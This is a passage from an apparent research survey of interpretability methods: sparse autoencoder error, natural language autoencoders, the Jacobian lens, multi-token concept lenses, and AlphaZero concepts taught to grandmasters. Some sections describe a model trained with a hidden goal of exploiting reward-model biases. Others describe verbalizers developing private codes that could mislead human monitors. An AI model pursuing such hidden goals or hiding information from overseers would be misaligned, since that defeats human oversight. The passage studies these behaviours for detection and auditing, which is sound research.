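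We would expect this if much of the error came from missing features with nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose two features are missing, with perpendicular directions $y_1$ and $y_2$ and fixed strengths of 2 and 3. The error's squared length is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. If the rest of the activation is perpendicular to both directions, the activation's dot product with $2y_1+3y_2$ equals the error's squared length in each case.

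Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less accurate when the two SAEs differed more in size.

In the middle layers that the researchers studied most closely, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same for a given number of active features. In other layers, the nonlinear FVU also fell somewhat. If the trend in the middle layers continues, a larger dictionary will remove more of the linear error but none of the nonlinear error. The fitted curves suggest that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size.

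### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each of the linear and nonlinear parts of the error to see whether they contain different things. The error came from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 features, and its two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on the linear part. When Llama 3.1 70B used descriptions of 1,000 random features from each SAE to predict where those features were active, it scored about five percentage points lower on the features from the nonlinear part.

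These differences are small, and neither SAE reconstructed its part of the error well. The results suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but they don't show that it contains none. Describable features also don't show that either part contains concepts the model has learned, since SAEs trained on random networks have describable features too.

Both parts affect the model's predictions. When the researchers added one part back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of Gemma on the result, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The linear part may have helped slightly more than its size would suggest. But the improvement from the nonlinear part doesn't show that it represents anything, because adding it back also corrects distortions that the SAE introduced.

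The error also matters when researchers trace how a model arrives at an output. The survey reports results for an 18-layer model in which sparse features replaced the MLPs. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through no error terms. The figure rose to 61% with transcoders whose features could write to several layers. These percentages can't be compared with FVU, which is a different quantity.

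A better encoder barely reduces the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions fixed but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for the best combination of features for each activation, using the same number of active features as before. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, while nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant. Errors in the original encoder's feature selection therefore probably explain little of the nonlinear error, unless gradient pursuit also failed to find much better combinations.

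SAE reconstructions of the preceding layer's outputs were somewhat more successful, but they still predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, depending on which component the researchers used.

### What the error could contain

Engels and colleagues propose a model of the activation in which the error has three sources. Let $y_i$ be the direction of the model's $i$-th true feature and $w_i$ its strength, and suppose the SAE has learned approximate versions, $\hat y_i$ and $\hat w_i$, of the $m$ most common ones. The error is then

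$$x-\hat x = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le m}\big(w_i y_i - \hat w_i \hat y_i\big)$$

The first sum contains features that the SAE hasn't learned. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ is anything that a few directions can't capture, including noise. The last sum contains the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and that the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's mistakes.

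They tested this on artificial data by treating an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations. They hid some features and added known amounts of noise, before reconstruction to imitate dense structure and after it to imitate SAE mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the two amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on sums of random directions, even without added noise. It may therefore be reliable only if real activations resemble SAE reconstructions, which is hard to check for the part that SAEs don't reconstruct.

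The linear part can also contain noise. In the example with three numbers, the third could be random on every token, and the matrix would still predict the error perfectly by copying that number. An ordinary missing feature can end up in the nonlinear part if it overlaps with learned features, which is common because of superposition. For example, if activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has learned two features, a missing third feature must overlap with them, and no matrix can fully separate the three.

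A linear map can predict the error without describing it. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, this map is a matrix with about 12.8 million entries. It predicts the combined contribution of everything missing from the reconstruction, but it doesn't separate the concepts or give examples of when each is present.

| Possible content | Effect of a larger dictionary | Could it include a nameless concept? |
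|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Learns more of them | Yes |
| Dense structure | Little, at the same sparsity | Yes, if the model uses it |
| Curved structure | Covers it more finely | Yes, or details of a concept the dictionary partly covers |
| Noise | Almost none | No |
| SAE mistakes | Uncertain | No, but they can distort one |

The evidence that dictionaries miss features is strongest for rare ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose features varied in frequency, and found that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones.

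The missing features can be easier to find in specialised text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a small second SAE to predict the error of an existing one on text from a single domain. The second SAE had 1,024 features, of which about five were active on each token. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it recovered between a quarter and a half of the missing variance:

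| Text | Variance explained by the original SAE | With the second SAE | Share of missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% |

On general text, the second SAE was hardly ever active and barely changed the reconstruction, so the new features were largely specific to their domain. The training text seems to have mattered more than using the error as a target. On the UN debates, adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the original dictionary and training only those worked about as well, although it used slightly more active features.

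A dictionary trained entirely on one domain also leaves less error in that domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general ones of similar size. Their remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly, as expected if they had learned medical features that the general SAEs lacked.

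O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. Nonlinear FVU is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear error seems to have grown in absolute terms as well. Specialising the dictionary therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives which patterns can remain in the reconstruction error. At the end of training, no small change to a feature should improve the loss, so the error can't contain a pattern that an existing feature could easily capture by changing when it is active. A pattern that varies widely while the existing features are inactive can remain. These limits apply only to the kind of text used in training. When the researchers took SAEs trained on web text and tested them on code, the error contained structure that existing features could usefully have captured.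 The clearest cases involved features that tracked formatting in web text but were active on whitespace in code.

Curved structure is another plausible source of error, because a sparse sum of fixed directions can only approximate a curve. On the time-of-year circle, doubling the number of features from eight to sixteen cuts the error from 5% of the squared length to about 1.3%. The error approaches zero as features are added, so curvature alone doesn't create a permanent floor. But by the same reasoning, halving the error for a curved shape with 16 dimensions would take about 256 times as many features, so in practice the error could appear to have a floor.

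*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) measured how well SAEs reconstruct 150 artificial shapes with different numbers of dimensions and amounts of curvature. SAEs reconstructed the flat shapes almost perfectly. For most of the shapes, the number of dimensions best predicted how fast the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature best predicted the error left by the largest dictionary.

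Zaher and colleagues then analysed 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers where the activations were more curved. These measurements predicted the rate in layers left out of the fit better than layer depth did. They could estimate an error floor for only six layers, three in each model. In both models, the floor was higher in layers with more curvature and more dimensions. This pattern is suggestive, but the two properties tend to rise together in real layers, and six layers are too few to separate their effects.

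The evidence for dense structure is less direct. Some dense features seem to track useful quantities, such as position, and a sparse dictionary could leave part of a similar quantity in the error. But Engels and colleagues include dense structure in their model of activations only as a hypothesis to explain the error, and they haven't isolated it from noise in a real language model.

### Why readable features don't rule out unnamed concepts

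Even if every feature in a dictionary had a short and accurate description, the model could still have concepts that people have no words for, because those concepts could be in the reconstruction error.

General dictionaries leave out many concepts that have names. O'Neill and colleagues tested a general dictionary on medical text, and its well-described features included "the term 'often'" and "articles 'a' and 'an'". The medical dictionary had features for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. Someone who had seen only the general dictionary could have concluded that Gemma represented medical text mainly through common words.

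Training favours features that occur often and account for a lot of variance, whether or not they matter to the model. The survey describes an SAE with 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output, and an SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations used only two features for it. An SAE that uses hundreds of features this way could leave out an important concept that accounts for little variance.

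Reducing the total error can't rule out such a concept either. Suppose a concept is present on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on that token. Leaving it out would raise the overall FVU by only about one part in a million. An SAE could explain 99.9% of the variance and still miss hundreds of concepts like this.

However, a large error could consist of noise, the SAE's mistakes and features for nameable things like London boroughs, so its size isn't evidence of nameless concepts. To find such evidence, researchers would have to extract something specific from the error, as Koriagin and colleagues did, and then test it in the same way as any other poorly described feature.

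An SAE trained on another SAE's error may learn where the first one tends to fail. For example, if a general feature is inactive on forty exceptions, the second SAE could learn a feature that is active only on those exceptions. That feature might look like a strange new concept and be hard to describe, even though the model has no such concept. Researchers would also need to check for this, and could do so by training several larger SAEs directly on the activations. A feature should have a counterpart in some of them if it reflects something in the model, but in none if it reflects the first SAE's failures.

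## How much of an activation can be put into words

Newer methods skip the dictionary and have a language model describe the whole activation in ordinary text. If a second model rebuilds the activation from that text, the accuracy of the reconstruction seems to measure how much of the activation can be put into words.

### How natural language autoencoders work

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

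The verbalizer receives the activation inside a fixed prompt, in place of the vector that would normally represent one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text, and a final learned step converts its own activation at the last token into a prediction. Training minimises the average squared error

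$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim V(x)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $z$ is the text that the verbalizer $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's prediction. The researchers rescale every activation to length one, so the text doesn't have to convey its overall size.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3–0.4.

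Reinforcement learning then trains both models together. The verbalizer writes texts for each activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's prediction is closer to that activation, while the reconstructor learns from the new texts. Because the loss doesn't require readable text, training also includes a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it made after the warm start. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as FVE rose. With both the warm start and the penalty, the texts stayed readable, and the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

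The verbalizer's text can mention things that haven't yet appeared in what the model has read or written. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line. The researchers rewrote this text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two predictions to the model's activation. Opus then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

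NLAs can also express concepts that a dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text and applied both to a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that linked them, reward model bias, even though it has an ordinary name. The NLA's verbalizer described such habits as "known reward model biases" or something similar. The NLA had an advantage, because its two models started as copies of the altered Haiku and so already contained its knowledge.

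### What the missing part could contain

An FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be content that people have no words for, but several more ordinary causes would produce the same gap.

One possible explanation for the imperfect reconstructions is that the texts are too short. Suppose an activation has 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, and that these are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Information theory then implies that reaching an FVE of 0.75 would take at least one bit per number, or 3,584 bits, and each further halving of the error would take another 1,792. A 500-token English text carries perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 bits, since each token is partly predictable from the ones before it. Real activations are easier to describe because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions, but the last part of the error still takes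 the most bits to remove. A text could therefore fall well short of a perfect reconstruction even if every property of the activation had a name.

The models are also not fully trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount. The figure of 0.6–0.8 therefore depends on when training stopped as well as on how well the reconstructor reads the texts. FVE also isn't a good guide to how informative the texts are. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of five tests of what a reader could learn from its texts.

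Some information may be easy to state but not worth the space. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tracked what their texts revealed. In the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, the texts became better indicators of which historical period a book came from and which technique the model was using on a maths problem. With further training, they became worse indicators of both, although this information was no harder to state and the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer was replacing it with details that reduced the error more.

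The squared error can also give no credit for true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for activations of length one, the lowest average error a reconstructor can reach after reading the text $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert_2$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that the text could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four did. The lowest possible error is 2 with or without the text. The missing variance therefore can't be read as a measure of missing words.

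An activation may contain information that the model can't express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such information "unverbalizable" and say it is unclear how much it limits NLAs. A partial test would be to train a second NLA without the readability penalty, using texts of the same length. If its FVE were hardly higher, the need for readable English would explain little of the gap. A much higher FVE would be ambiguous, because a private code can also pack more bits into each token.

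### Whether meaning carries the recovered part

The two models could have recovered some of the 60–80% through a hidden code rather than through what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow with training. Cutting a text to two or three sentences removed information and, as expected, lowered FVE much more.

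These tests make a hidden code in the exact wording unlikely, but they could miss a more systematic one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can establish what the words mean to a reader. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a person reading the text would get the animals wrong. Denamganaï tested for such private conventions by giving a verbalizer's texts to a reconstructor from another NLA family, which had never trained with that verbalizer. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did no worse than the original reconstructor. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better on some of the texts, a sign that it and the verbalizer had developed private conventions.

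A larger problem is that many of the statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's statements about the passages it was run on. About 64% of the statements about a passage's theme were true, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about specific details. False statements tended to be on topic. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

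The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, although the researchers had expected it to fall because deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B and two other open models, the rate rose as the reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. They gave a language model only the verbalizer's text and asked it to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options. Separately, a judge compared each statement with the passage.

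| NLA | Correct continuation picked | Statements unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Released, Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Released, Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Released, Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |
| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| Retrained, Gemma 3 12B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Retrained, Apertus v1.5 8B | 96.0% | 81.3% |

A text can be mostly false and still useful because it gets the general content right and only the details wrong. One passage gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen verbalizer correctly wrote that the passage was giving someone's actual full name, but then invented three different names. Knowing that a real name follows a stage name can help the reconstructor a lot, and the invented names may help too if they resemble the real one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*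 (2026) likewise describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false statement.

In an experiment that Denamganaï cites, researchers trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B from deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained from ordinary summaries. Only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other NLA. Both plausibility rates are far below those for Opus 4.6, so the small model and limited training data may exaggerate the problem. The experiment still shows that a good reconstruction doesn't require an accurate text.

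However, the false details don't seem to be essential. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements and a penalty for false ones during a short final phase of training. This improved accuracy substantially. Of the other abilities they tested, only the detection of concepts they had artificially added to the activation got clearly worse. When they used the same reward throughout training, the texts became vague.

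### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a true text may not explain the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. The phrase "the man in the red hat" can be enough to find someone in a crowd, but it doesn't describe what he is doing there. Similarly, a text might pick out an activation but misdescribe its role in the model.

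The best reply is that researchers can test the role separately by editing the text, as they did with the rabbit. In another test, a system prompt rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not include a particular answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the activation and the choice. They point out that the activation could still be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output, since all of these would respond to the same steering.

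The objection matters even more for concepts that people have no words for. The reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so if the verbalizer copied out the whole passage, the reconstructor could process it much as the model did and recover the activation almost exactly. The recovered activation would include any nameless concept, even though the text didn't describe it. For example, the reconstructor could recover the invented dialogue feature, which readers could recognise but not describe, from a quotation of the dialogue. An FVE of 1 therefore wouldn't show that every part of the activation can be described.

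Real NLAs do some copying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found sentences quoted word for word in the verbalizer's texts, but the training passages were longer than the 500 tokens available to the verbalizer, so it couldn't copy everything. Other evidence comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. If the word never appears in the text the model processes, copying can't explain how a verbalizer recovers it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers trained on the original models produced the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

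Denamganaï measured how much a reader can learn from an NLA's text about the conversation behind it. In one task, the reader had to find the conversation that an account described. In a harder one, the reader had to choose between a true account of a conversation and fluent false versions with one or two details changed. Scores run from 0% for guessing from unrelated evidence to 100% for a perfect result. Readers of the Qwen texts scored 58% to 74% on the first task. On the second, a language model reading the texts scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Readers can therefore use NLA texts to identify the right conversation, but the texts lose most of the details that separate a true account from a false one, as one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

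Denamganaï also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It scored 19% on the harder task. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, so their training can't include concepts nobody has words for. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted the results by up to 10% in either direction. An NLA gets no such cue, so its texts are better evidence when they mention something unexpected.

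### The Jacobian lens and the shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of an activation that a model is ready to put into words itself. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Strengthening an activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

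The average uses 1,000 ordinary passages. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measure how a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ would change the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

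The matrix $J_\ell$ maps an activation $x$ to its average effect on the final layer, and $W_U$ converts that effect into a score for every token. Averaging over many passages keeps the model's general tendency to mention something and removes the effects of any one context. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did when they read tokens from feature directions.

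The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions. They compare it with the global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once while most processing continues without awareness. About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

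That small share accounts for much of a representation's effect on what the model reports. A median of 6–7% of a concept's full representation lay in the J-space. When the researchers tried to change which item Sonnet said it was thinking of, using only that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest at the same strength. Removing the most active J-lens directions sharply reduced Sonnet's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still write fluently, classify sentences and recognise correct answers.

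Similarly, only a small fraction of SAE features have directions that align with the J-space, and the rest are mostly low-level features for syntax and bookkeeping. Many of these may be hard to describe, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't compare description scores for features inside and outside the J-space, which would be an easy and informative test.

Anthropic also published invited reviews. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, calls the result a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. The review also lists differences between the model and the brain. The model's capacity of 25 concepts looks large next to the three or four items of human working memory, although many of the 25 are related words for one idea. The model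 also largely lacks the self-sustaining activity that holds information in the brain's workspace. In their first draft, the reviewers objected that the paper hadn't shown all-or-none entry into the workspace, and Anthropic then added an experiment with ambiguous inputs. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture of two country names, but from about a third of the way through the model it switched sharply to one or the other.

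Another reviewer, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The replication also showed how much the lens depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". This token tended to appear on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could have been prose. Weakening this token and three similar ones made the model worse at working out the context. An English vocabulary has no single token for this phrase, so the same lens on an English-language model could miss an equivalent concept.

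### What a model can't report and what people can't name

The J-lens measures what a model is ready to output, while the argument for nameless concepts concerns what people can put into words, so the J-lens result doesn't show that 90% of an activation is beyond words. NLAs suggest that what people can describe differs greatly from what the model is ready to output. Their texts recover 60–80% of the variance, most of which presumably lies outside the J-space. The percentages come from different measures and partly different models, so they can't simply be subtracted. But verbalizers often produce descriptions like "the final word is cut off in the middle", which a person could easily give but a model would rarely need to output.

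People have a phrase for the number of characters in a line, but whether that number is in a model's J-space depends on what the model has to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of fixed width. When Sonnet only had to continue a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared in the J-lens, Sonnet answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

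Models have trouble reporting some information even when asked for it. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen was usually more accurate from NLA texts about its own activations than from the original document. The activations therefore seem to contain information that Qwen fails to use in its answers, although the verbalizer that writes the NLA texts could in principle add its own guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so the tasks were hard for Qwen in particular.

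Information that is easy to put into words can also fail to appear in any of these texts. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran them without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the hint never appeared in the NLA texts, and readers of the oracle's answers or the logit lens learned little about it either. Bazzani and Mossing got no improvement on a similar test and suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done, though the probe result suggests that they contain at least some. Ordinary words are enough to say "the hint changed the answer", so the absence of this information from a text doesn't show that it can't be put into words.

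All of these cases involve information that the model doesn't report but that people can name, partly because of how researchers choose their tests. To test for a writer's native language in a text, for example, they have to know that it is there and what to call it. They can't test this way for a concept that has no name, so the lack of examples is weak evidence of how common nameless concepts are.

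Conversely, a model might be able to convey a concept that people have no word for, by giving examples or using a word it has learned for the purpose. The J-lens wouldn't show this concept by name, because the vocabulary has no token for it. It might show several loosely related words instead, and that output would be hard to tell apart from what it shows when several ordinary concepts are present at once.

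### Concepts that take several tokens

Many ordinary concepts would also look scattered, because their names are longer than one token. When Llama 3.1 8B has to complete a sentence with "event horizon", it should first represent the concept of a black hole, but the J-lens can show only "black". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't help, since "hole black" would have the same sum.

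Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extend the lens in two steps. They first take high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first words and have the model complete each one into a phrase, using the original text as context. They then find a direction for each phrase. To do this, they ask the model to remember the phrase and follow it with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The phrase's direction is a weighted average of what it adds to the activations on that sentence:

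$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t - \mu_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the sentence when the model is remembering phrase $C$, $\mu_t$ is the typical activation at the same token, and the weights $\alpha_t$ sum to one. The method, Concept Lens, ranks the phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original activation.

To check the directions, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and compared the direction for the pair with the J-lens direction for the whole word. The correct word was the closest match in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, against at most 66.8% for simpler ways of combining the two parts. Swapping one phrase's direction for another also changed the models' answers as expected.

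On 2,400 questions that each involved an unstated concept several tokens long, Concept Lens ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time, averaged over five models. This rose to 54.5% when the first words came from a related lens, the R-lens. An earlier method that uses a fixed list of phrases reached 21.7%. Most failures happened because the model never proposed the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens.

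Some of the phrases would be hard to guess from the output. In one example, two puzzles led to the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", but one contained a contradiction. Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. A single-token lens might have shown only a fragment of the longer phrase, and someone could have mistaken that fragment for a strange or nameless concept. The 10% share of the J-space is therefore probably too low even as an estimate of what models can report.

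Concept Lens still ranks only phrases that the model can write, and one of them always comes first, so for a concept without a name it would return the nearest phrase. Researchers could look for activations that no candidate matches well, but the low success rate without help shows that the model would often just have failed to propose an ordinary phrase that fits.

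## Machine concepts that people or models have been taught

People might learn a model's concept from examples and apply it correctly to new cases, yet still be unable to explain it to others in words. That would be better evidence that the concept has no name than a failed search for a phrase, which can't show that none exists. Researchers have collected parts of this evidence for a chess program, protein models and words invented for language models.

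### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that grandmasters lack and then tried to teach them. Like SAE researchers, they treat a concept as a direction in the activations, but they find the directions differently. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and some worse ones, and looked for the sparsest vector $v$ that separates them:

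$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred continuation and a worse one. In practice the inequality needs a margin, or the all-zero vector would satisfy it. The resulting vector represents something that the preferred continuation has more of at every step. The researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. These positions were more likely to involve things that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

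Two filters then removed most of the vectors. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, the researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained this student to copy the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested whether a concept was novel. The researchers computed the main directions along which AlphaZero's activations vary, once for its own games and once for human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

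Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
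| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Scores went up on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and went down on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 times its standard error, but a sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gives a p-value of 0.11. The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept.

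A bigger problem is that the human test had no control group. The grandmasters studied only solutions to positions chosen for their unusual plans, so they may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. Their test on networks, which did have a control, gives some reason to worry. Student networks trained on a concept's positions improved more on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was general chess skill. Each grandmaster had studied different concepts, so even with four players the researchers could have tested each one on another's concepts as a control.

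It also isn't clear that language lacked words for these concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster went from solving none of this concept's four puzzles to solving two, and called one of its ideas "not natural". A chess player can follow this explanation of the puzzle. It is harder to describe what the concept's puzzles have in common, and Schut and colleagues concede that this may not be immediately clear. They describe another concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They didn't test whether another grandmaster would learn as much from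 a label as from the examples.

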